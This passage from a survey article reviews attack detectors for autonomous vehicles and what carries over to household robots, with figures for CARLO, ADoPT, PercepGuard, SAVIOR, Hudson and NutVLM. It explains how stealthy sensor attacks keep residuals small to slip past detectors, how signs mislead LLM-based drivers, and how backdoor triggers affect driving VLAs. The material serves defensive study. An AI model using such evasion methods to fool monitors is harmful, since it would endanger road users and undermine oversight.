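|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake cars detected | 97.2% | 98.6% | 48.0% |
| Fake cyclists detected | 98.3% | 95.0% | 49.4% |
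| Fake pedestrians detected | 95.2% | 56.9% | 48.0% |
| False alarms, dense test | 4.5% | 20.7% | 47.2% |
| Sparse fake cars detected | 85.4% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| False alarms, sparse test | 9.3% | 16.6% | 47.9% |

CARLO did little better than chance in the test by Cho and colleagues. One reason may be that they counted results by frame rather than by object, and a frame can contain many objects. If a detector wrongly flags 6% of real objects, a frame with ten of them has a 46% chance of a false alarm.

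ADoPT's reported figures are optimistic. Cho and colleagues chose different clustering settings for dense and sparse phantoms, but a car's owner would not know which kind to prepare for. They also appear to have chosen the settings using the same data that they report results on. Even a false alarm rate of 4.5% of frames means 27 false alarms a minute at ten frames a second. Each check also took 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 29 metres. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

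ADoPT was tested only on phantoms that lasted one frame, which is a more basic limit. A phantom that lasts longer gradually builds up a history of its own. Cho and colleagues suggest deleting the false points as soon as the software detects them, so they never become part of that history, but they did not test this. ADoPT also can't yet detect attacks that make real objects disappear.

Other attacks leave an object in place but change its class, for example by making the camera software classify the car ahead as a person. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which tracks the object's bounding box from frame to frame. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, predicts the object's class using only the position of the box's centre and the box's height and width. If the camera software classifies the object as a person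 but the network predicts a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

PercepGuard needs about five frames of video, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. Their test videos had five frames a second, so five frames lasted a full second. On real driving videos, PercepGuard detected nearly all attacks by an attacker who did not know about it. It also raised false alarms for 5% of normal objects, so a car that passes ten objects a minute would get a false alarm every two minutes on average.

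The detection rate fell to 85.7% against an adaptive attacker, who also changed the shape of the box. Man and colleagues then gave the network the car's own speed and the object's relative speed, and tested the network in a simulator against attackers who controlled different sensors.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Attacks detected | Attacks that succeeded unnoticed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Camera | 99.4% | 0.6% |
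| Camera and lidar | 97.9% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% | 13.3% |
| Camera, speed sensor and lidar | 72.7% | 24.8% |

The car's own speed was the most useful extra measurement. The network can partly work out relative speed from how fast the box grows or shrinks, so false lidar data affects it little. It can't work out the car's own speed from the box. The speed sensor is also hard to falsify, because an attacker must get within a few centimetres of it.

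In trials with a real car, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks that used patches shown on a screen or cast by a projector. The true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 85%.

Some of the same researchers later built *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), which checks an object using estimates of its parts. They report that an adaptive attacker needs perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) combine several kinds of evidence about each object. They argue that existing defences still need to become more robust without becoming too slow for driving.

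### Whether the readings fit the vehicle's motion

A car or drone has to obey the laws of physics, so its next position and angle depend on its present motion and the commands it receives. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, call these relationships control invariants. They describe the vehicle with two equations:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *A x*ₖ + *B u*ₖ

*ŷ*ₖ = *C x*ₖ + *D u*ₖ

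Here *x*ₖ is the vehicle's state at step *k*, such as its speed and angle, *u*ₖ is the target it is trying to reach, and *ŷ*ₖ is the predicted sensor reading. Choi and colleagues find the matrices *A* to *D* by recording normal trips and choosing the values that fit best. The residual is the difference between the actual reading *y*ₖ and the prediction:

*r*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ

For example, a car driving straight might check its satellite position twice a second. If each reading is 0.8 metres further left than the model predicts, each residual is 0.8. A CUSUM test with an allowance of 0.2 and a threshold of 2 would subtract the allowance from each residual and add the remaining 0.6 to a running total. It would raise the alarm at the fourth reading, when the total reaches 2.4.

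Choi and colleagues instead add up the errors in a fixed time window and then start again from zero, which filters out brief disturbances such as wind. They applied the method to eleven drones and small ground vehicles. It raised no false alarms in normal operation and used less than 2.3% extra computing time.

SAVIOR, from 2020, improves both parts of this design. It predicts readings with nonlinear equations, which describe turns and tilts more accurately, and uses CUSUM instead of a time window, so an attacker can't hide by waiting for the window to reset. On a drone, it detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2%, while a detector with linear equations and a time window had a false alarm rate of about 40% at a similar detection rate. SAVIOR detected a false satellite position after 0.2 seconds. On a model car, it detected a half-metre shift in the measured distance from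 the lane after 0.1 seconds.

These tests didn't include a full-size car. In simulation, wind gusts also caused false alarms on the drone because the equations assumed still air. Adding a wind sensor solved that problem.

A patient attacker can avoid an alarm by keeping every residual small. *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2020) found that detectors of this family missed such attacks, some of which made the vehicle crash or miss its target by a long way. A better model still reduces the damage. When researchers falsified a simulated drone's altitude for 20 seconds without triggering the linear detector, the drone crashed. To avoid triggering SAVIOR, they had to use much smaller errors, and the drone drifted slightly and then recovered.

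*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (late 2026) makes the problem harder. It starts from a known result about checks that use only one moment's readings. If the sensors measure *y* = *Hx* plus noise and an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, the estimated state shifts by exactly *c* and the size of the residual stays the same.

Suppose two sensors both measure a car's position as 10 metres. If an attacker adds 3 metres to one of them, the average is 11.5 and each sensor differs from it by 1.5. If the attacker adds 3 metres to both, the average is 13 and neither sensor differs from it, so a detector that only compares the two misses the attack. A detector that also predicts motion has a better chance of catching it, because a car can't jump 3 metres in a tenth of a second. The attacker then has to keep the false path believable from one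 moment to the next and consistent with any sensors they don't control.

Earlier stealthy attacks usually required detailed knowledge of the vehicle or its detector. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434 Risk Assessment* (2026) examines whether an attacker could instead learn from recordings of normal driving alone. It also warns that detectors that perform well against conventional attacks on a car's internal network may still miss attacks crafted to look normal.

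### What the car does after an alarm

A car that can tell which data are false may be able to keep driving. The defence by Xiao and colleagues deletes the phantom, and a car with a suspect satellite receiver can navigate for a while by lidar and a map. Keeping the car moving matters because attackers often use phantoms to make it brake on a motorway or block a junction.

When the car can't continue safely, it performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, stopping in the least dangerous way available. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to switch on its hazard lights and aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping from 100 km/h takes about seven seconds and 96 metres. While stopping, the car still needs to find its lane and avoid traffic, so it must have enough sensors that are still reliable.

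The manoeuvre can also be the wrong choice. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software had misjudged the kind of collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. There was no attack, but a false sensor reading could cause the same kind of error.

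A stopped or uncertain car can ask for remote assistance. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, says its remote staff answer questions and suggest routes while the car's software keeps control of the driving. The staff may recognize an object as a phantom if it doesn't appear in the video, but a manipulated camera image is harder for them to detect if it is all they receive.

Many cars may also need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. An attacker who triggered alarms across a fleet could have a similar effect.

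Fleet-wide monitoring can reveal patterns that no single car could detect. A car that raises alarms all over the city probably has a faulty sensor, but if many cars raise the same alarm at one junction, the cause is probably something there, such as an adversarial patch or low sun on a wet road. The operator can then route other cars around the junction while someone goes to inspect it.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

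UN Regulation No. 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle. In the EU it has applied to new types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. It sets requirements for both the vehicle and the manufacturer.

The manufacturer must build measures into each type of vehicle that detect and prevent cyberattacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring, and preserve data so that investigators can analyse attempted or successful attacks. It must also have processes to monitor continually for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, including in vehicles already on the road, and to detect and respond to them. It must be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs while respecting the privacy of owners and drivers.

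At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results, including relevant information on new attacks, to the approval authority or its technical service. The manufacturer must also confirm that its protective measures still work. If the reporting or response is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's security management system, which the manufacturer needs for new approvals.

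The regulation sets no detection rate, false-alarm limit or maximum delay, and it doesn't require any of the four kinds of check described here. Its list of threats includes false satellite-navigation messages and interference with sensors. Its coverage of a printed patch on a road sign is less clear, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a patch leaves the car's components untouched.

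ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to organize the work for a vehicle's electronics from design to decommissioning, including risk assessment, continual monitoring and the handling of vulnerabilities. The standard is voluntary, but manufacturers commonly use it as evidence that their processes satisfy the regulation. It doesn't prescribe particular detectors either.

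In a risk assessment under the standard, engineers rate how much harm an attack could do and how feasible it is. They commonly rate feasibility by estimating the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge an attacker would need. If attackers can use recorded driving to learn how to fake sensor readings without being detected, they need less inside knowledge, and engineers may have to raise the feasibility ratings of attacks they had considered unlikely.

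### What operators are known to use

There is no public evidence that any robotaxi operator uses CARLO, ADoPT, PercepGuard or SAVIOR. The 2020 paper that introduced CARLO found no open-source driving platform that checked whether objects detected by lidar were consistent with how solid objects block light. University researchers ran the later test in Baidu's Apollo, so it doesn't show that Baidu adopted the defence.

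Operators say publicly that they use several kinds of sensor, monitor their systems for faults and have remote staff. Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, so they could compare the sensors' readings to detect attacks, but how far they do so is not public. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, which rules out most comparisons between different kinds of sensor.

The most important numbers are also missing: how many sensor attacks took place, how many the cars detected and how often they raised a false alarm. Manufacturers send their reports under Regulation No. 155 to authorities, which don't normally publish them, and the United States doesn't apply the regulation. US crash reports are public, and Khan, Islam and Hasan cite 617 crashes involving autonomous vehicles between July 2021 and May 2024, but a crash count doesn't provide any of these numbers.

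## What carries over from driving to general-purpose robots

Researchers have built attack detectors for vehicles since at least 2018, and many countries legally require car makers to detect attacks. Some of the methods transfer to general-purpose robots, but others depend on features of the road that a kitchen lacks. There is also less evidence for these methods than their age suggests.

| | Autonomous vehicles | General-purpose robots |
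|---|---|---|
| Redundant sensors | Cameras, radar and often lidar measure the same objects | Often only cameras measure the surroundings, while joint sensors measure the robot |
| Normal behaviour | Much the same on every trip: keep to the lane, obey signals, hit nothing | Depends on the task, the room and the user |
| Language input | Traditionally a destination and a few commands | Almost any order, plus text in the surroundings |
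| Contact with objects | Nearly always a failure | Necessary for most tasks |
| Time to react | Usually seconds or less | Less than a second near a hand, minutes if the robot is stuck |
| Safe fallback | Slow down and stop away from traffic | Depends on the robot's posture, its load and who is nearby |
| Fleet data | Many similar vehicles use the same roads | Designs and tasks vary, and homes are private |
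| Legal duties | Approval depends on monitoring for attacks | General rules on machinery and connected products |

### Sensors and touch

A car's camera and radar can both measure the vehicle ahead, so an attacker who spoofs only one makes their readings disagree. Comparing a robot's camera image with its joint positions works on the same principle but covers less, because the joint readings contain no information about, say, a mug in front of the robot. To check the mug, the robot needs a second sensor that measures its surroundings, such as a depth camera.

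A robot can also check what it sees by touch, which a car can't safely do. If the image shows a mug 8 centimetres wide and the gripper closes completely without resistance, either the grasp missed or the mug isn't there. An object's weight could likewise reveal a false label. This evidence comes only after the robot has reached for the object, but that may still be before it pours or serves anything.

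Contact with objects makes other checks harder. A detector that predicts a drone's motion from its commands could also predict the motion of an arm moving through empty air. But if the arm lifts a one-kilogram bag 60 centimetres out from its shoulder, the shoulder motor needs about 6 newton-metres of extra torque, and a detector that assumes an empty hand would raise an alarm. The software could estimate the load after each grasp, but it might then attribute the effects of an attack to an unusually heavy bag.

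In both fields, a cross-check fails if the attacker makes the false readings agree. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that this often requires compromising several sensors at once. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) suggests using sensors that an attacker would have to spoof in different ways, or hardware that proves nobody has altered a reading. Such hardware could protect a robot's joint readings, but it wouldn't help against an adversarial patch, because the camera records the patch correctly.

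### What counts as normal

The lidar detector ADoPT flags objects without a history, since cars do not appear from nowhere. In a kitchen, objects constantly seem to do so, as when people put down mugs and open drawers, or when the robot's own arm hides something and then reveals it. The same rule would raise a false alarm each time this happened in view of the camera.

A narrower rule might work better. Mugs rarely move by themselves, so the software could check whether a hand or the gripper had recently been where a new object appeared. That would require reliable hand tracking. It also wouldn't catch an attacker who walks in and puts a misleading note on the counter, because a hand would have been where the note appeared.

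Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on cars, drones and ground robots. They conclude that consistency checks work best outdoors, where there are many things to compare. Indoors, a robot may have only a bare table and a few objects to compare.

Abnormal behaviour is also harder to define for a general-purpose robot because it depends on the task. A car that leaves the road is almost always doing something wrong, but a robot that picks up a knife may be preparing food. In a factory, where a robot repeats a few jobs, the range of normal behaviour can be as narrow as it is in driving. In its tests against GoBA, the backdoor detector TMT raised far more false alarms on new tasks than on familiar ones. An owner could make attacks somewhat easier to detect by limiting the robot to a list of known jobs, but would lose much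 of the reason for buying a general-purpose robot.

Driving systems may be losing the advantage of not taking instructions in language. *All You Need for Object Detection* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi et al., 2025) describes language models that let people question a car about its sensor data and maps. Once such a model also influences the driving, car makers will need the instruction filters that robot makers are now developing. Printed signs have already misled driving systems in the CHAI experiments.

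### Slowing down and stopping

A car on a motorway can't brake hard at every suspicious frame, because the vehicle behind might hit it. A robot arm on a bench usually has nothing behind it and can slow down for a second with little disruption, so its designer can set a lower threshold for slowing down than would be safe for braking in a car. A robot that is merely stuck can also wait for a large model to examine the video, which a moving car can't do.

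Stopping completely is easier for a car than for a general-purpose robot. Pulling over works in most situations on the road, but a robot carrying a pan of hot soup needs a clear surface, a working gripper and a path without people to put it down safely.

Driving companies deal with difficult conditions partly by avoiding them. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *AD²* that current driving systems typically operate only in certain places or conditions. A robot could follow a similar rule for each action. Before lifting a pan, for example, the planner would check that the robot could put it down somewhere safe at every point along the way, and ask for help if it couldn't. The robot would then have a fallback before any alarm is raised, but the check relies on camera images that an attacker might have changed.

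### How mature is attack detection in driving?

Driving is ahead of general-purpose robotics in its choice of sensors and in regulation, but it is not clearly ahead in showing that its detectors work. Operators publish no detection rates from the road. CARLO did much worse when other groups tested it, and PercepGuard did worse against attackers who controlled several sensors.

The attacks used in such tests also have limits. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combines sensors, as many real cars do. Some of the other 55 might fail on such a car even without a detector. A high detection rate against those attacks would be weak evidence that a detector catches the ones that survive sensor fusion, which are the ones that matter.

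Defences for reading road signs have a similar record. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) rebuilt several earlier defences and tested them against an attack that uses shadows. The defences were largely ineffective and often made the model worse at reading normal signs. They harden the model rather than detect attacks, but they are another case of published defences failing against a different attack.

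Zhang, Luo and colleagues exclude end-to-end driving and foundation models from their review as unusual designs, but Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) see an industry-wide shift towards them. Their paper, *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, cites Waymo's EMMA and NVIDIA's Alpamayo. According to *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026), this shift affects security because a conventional car contains the risks by keeping perception and planning in separate modules, whereas a vision-language model processes sensor data and control logic together.

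Detectors such as PercepGuard need the list of boxes and object classes that a separate perception module produces. An end-to-end driving model may not output this list, just as a VLA may not output a plan, so cars are becoming more like general-purpose robots in this respect.

### Hudson

In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use a language model to detect attacks on a car. They first tested four existing driving systems in which a language model chooses the manoeuvre from a written description of the scene. Attacks on object detection caused a crash or traffic violation in about 59% of scenarios, and attacks on object tracking did so in 72.5%. Two of the systems looked up similar past situations, all of them harmless, which made the model more likely to continue as usual.

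The Hudson system collects the position, speed and class of each object from the car's perception software over several frames. It puts these into a fixed text template with the weather and road type. It then prompts the model to look for three kinds of inconsistency: sudden changes between frames, movements that don't fit an object's speed, and objects that don't belong, such as a stop sign on a motorway. The model then outputs a manoeuvre, such as slowing down or changing lanes, with an explanation.

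The table shows the results with GPT-4 in a driving simulator. A decision counts as safe if it avoids both a collision and an unnecessary stop.

| Attack | Detected | Safe decision |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change an object's class | 100% | 100% |
| Remove an object | 100% | 100% |
| Add a vehicle | 96.7% | 100% |
| Add a stop sign | 90.0% | 13.3% |
| Add a pedestrian | 71.7% | 76.7% |
| Move a vehicle into the car's path | 97.2% | 100% |
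| Move a pedestrian into the car's path | 25.2% | 72.5% |
| Move a vehicle out of the car's path | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Move a pedestrian out of the car's path | 58.8% | 92.5% |

Overall, GPT-4 detected 83.3% of the attacks. Song and colleagues report that it made safe decisions in 86.4% of them, but that total uses a rate of 88% for the four tracking attacks, whose rates in the table average 77.5%. Using 77.5% instead gives a total of about 83%. Of the smaller models, Llama 3 detected 63.6% of the attacks and Gemma detected 73.6%.

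GPT-4 usually recognized that the false stop sign was suspicious but stopped anyway, which is what the attacker wanted. Stopping is a reasonable choice for a driver who isn't sure, so better detection alone wouldn't solve the problem. A robot that stops whenever it sees a strange note would have the same weakness.

Most of the difference came from the instructions in the prompt. Without them, GPT-4 made a safe decision in only 14.5% of attacks and never identified a scene as inconsistent. A language model evidently needs explicit instructions to check its sensor data.

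In 100 normal scenes, GPT-4 always made a safe decision, though in 10 it was more cautious than necessary. It wrongly called seven scenes inconsistent, so the actual false-alarm rate per scene could plausibly be between 3% and 14%. Two of the seven came from a simulator fault that changed a vehicle's identification number. In the other five, the model judged it unrealistic that nothing was around the car. This error would cause many false alarms at night, when roads are often empty.

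Hudson was also far too slow. GPT-4 took an average of 11.8 seconds to answer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 164 metres. Gemma, the fastest of the three, took 2.4 seconds, or 33 metres. Current models may be faster and more accurate, but Hudson would still rely on clean frames from before the attack. Every test gave the model four of these, and it did worse with fewer. A patch stuck to a road sign is there when the sign comes into view, so the car may never have a clean frame to compare. The same is true of a patch that was on a kitchen table before the robot started work.

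The design's fixed template would suit robots well. Software fills it in, so an attacker can change a number or a class but can't insert a sentence. A household robot could describe its surroundings to the LLM planner in the same way and keep the words on signs and labels out of the prompt unless the task requires reading them.

### Newer detectors for driving models

Later detectors are faster, but most have narrower tasks. Aldeen and colleagues use a vision-language model to check a car's satellite position. Every four seconds, the model can use images from the front camera and the car's speed, acceleration and rate of turn to classify the car as going straight, turning left, turning right or standing still. Other software does the same from the satellite positions. If the positions show a right turn, the system raises an alarm unless at least four of the last eight images also show one.

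The system's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 94% to 95% on recordings from public roads in Alabama. It detected every false turn and every case of false movement while the car stood still. The same kinds of model scored 23% to 32% without extra training. Calling the model only when other measurements suggested a change reduced the average computing time to about 70 milliseconds per four-second window.

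The team altered the recorded positions rather than transmitting false satellite signals. It is also unclear how much the vision-language model contributes, since a motion sensor alone can distinguish a left turn from a right one. The method doesn't cover an attack that shifts the position slowly while the car appears to drive normally, and Shen and colleagues used a similar attack in 2020 to push a car out of its lane.

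The useful idea for robots is to compare actions as described in words. Sentinel's progress check already does something similar by comparing a video of the robot with a description of its task.

NutVLM, which Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NutVLM*, built for driving models, detects manipulated images. A network trained on normal pictures reconstructs the image block by block, and the software measures where the reconstruction is poor:

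*C* = error in the largest connected region / error in the whole image

If the total error is 50 and the largest connected region accounts for 30 of it, *C* is 0.6, which suggests a patch. If the largest region accounts for only 5, *C* is 0.1, which suggests noise across the whole picture. NutVLM covers a patch with grey, and for noise it adds words to the prompt that are meant to direct the model's attention back to the scene.

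On driving videos, NutVLM's detector had an AUROC of 0.80 and an F1 score of 73.9%. Under the strongest attack, the defence raised the driving model's average score on questions about the scene from 40.9% to only 41.7%. The complete system processed 0.44 frames a second, compared with 0.46 without the prompt correction, so most of the delay comes from the rest of the system. The attacks were not designed to evade NutVLM.

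AD², by Sahu and colleagues, looks much better at first. It compares images from three overlapping cameras at two moments and decides whether they are normal or show one of three attacks: blur, coloured stripes or digitally added ghost objects. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, in 0.16 milliseconds each. Blurring the images only about twice a second reduced one driving model's score from 100 to 36.

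AD² was trained on the same three attacks it was tested on, and all the test images came from one simulated route. Two methods trained only on normal images did no better than guessing on the ghost objects, so a new kind of attack might get past AD² as well. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute at 20 checks a second.

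In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) examined a driving model's written reasoning, a signal that some robots also produce. The model, a VLA called Alpamayo R1, explains each planned path in a sentence. They added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images from 1,996 driving scenes and compared the results with those from the clean images. When the explanation changed, the path differed by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. These distances combine all 64 points on the path, so they correspond to about 2.7 and 0.5 metres at a typical point.

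Using a changed explanation as an alarm caught 64.7% of the large changes in the path, with false alarms in 10.2% of the other cases. This is more promising than the check on DeepThinkVLA's written plan, which image attacks hardly affected. The difference may be that this alarm compares the explanation with the one for a clean image, while the DeepThinkVLA check compares the plan with the instruction.

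On the road, however, there is no clean copy of the image. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing explanations from one moment to the next, but explanations also change when a traffic light turns green. They didn't test deliberate attacks, and the model took 8 to 15 seconds per frame. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 400 publications on cooperating vehicles and likewise finds that most evaluation takes place in simulation or on recorded data. It adds that coordination by foundation models has no verifiable real-time safety guarantees in open traffic.

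### What each field could borrow

Developers of driving models could borrow backdoor detectors from robotics. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* describes hidden triggers in driving models as largely unexplored, while robotics groups already have detectors that read a VLA's activations. A driving VLA has activations too, and its maker can record many normal trips. Experiments are needed to show whether a detector like TMT would work at road speed and in changing weather.

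Car researchers could also report false alarms per trip, as many robotics studies report them per rollout. They could try certified masking too, although its many model calls would be even harder to fit into a car's reaction time than a robot's.

Robot makers could borrow fleet monitoring, with some changes. Household robots may share a model, though unlike cars, they don't pass the same junctions. Suppose 1,000 robots each perform ten tasks a day with a false-alarm rate of 0.57% per task. The maker would expect about 57 alarms a day, and if the alarms were independent, chance would rarely push the number above 80. The maker would easily notice a jump to 200 after a software update, even though most owners would have seen no alarm. The robots could send only their scores, which would keep pictures of people's homes private.

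Robot makers have less legal reason than car makers to build systems that detect attacks. Car makers must keep looking for attacks, but under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, robot makers have to report a problem only once they become aware of it, and they are less likely to become aware of it without detectors. Requiring robot makers to monitor for attacks, as car makers must, would remove this difference.
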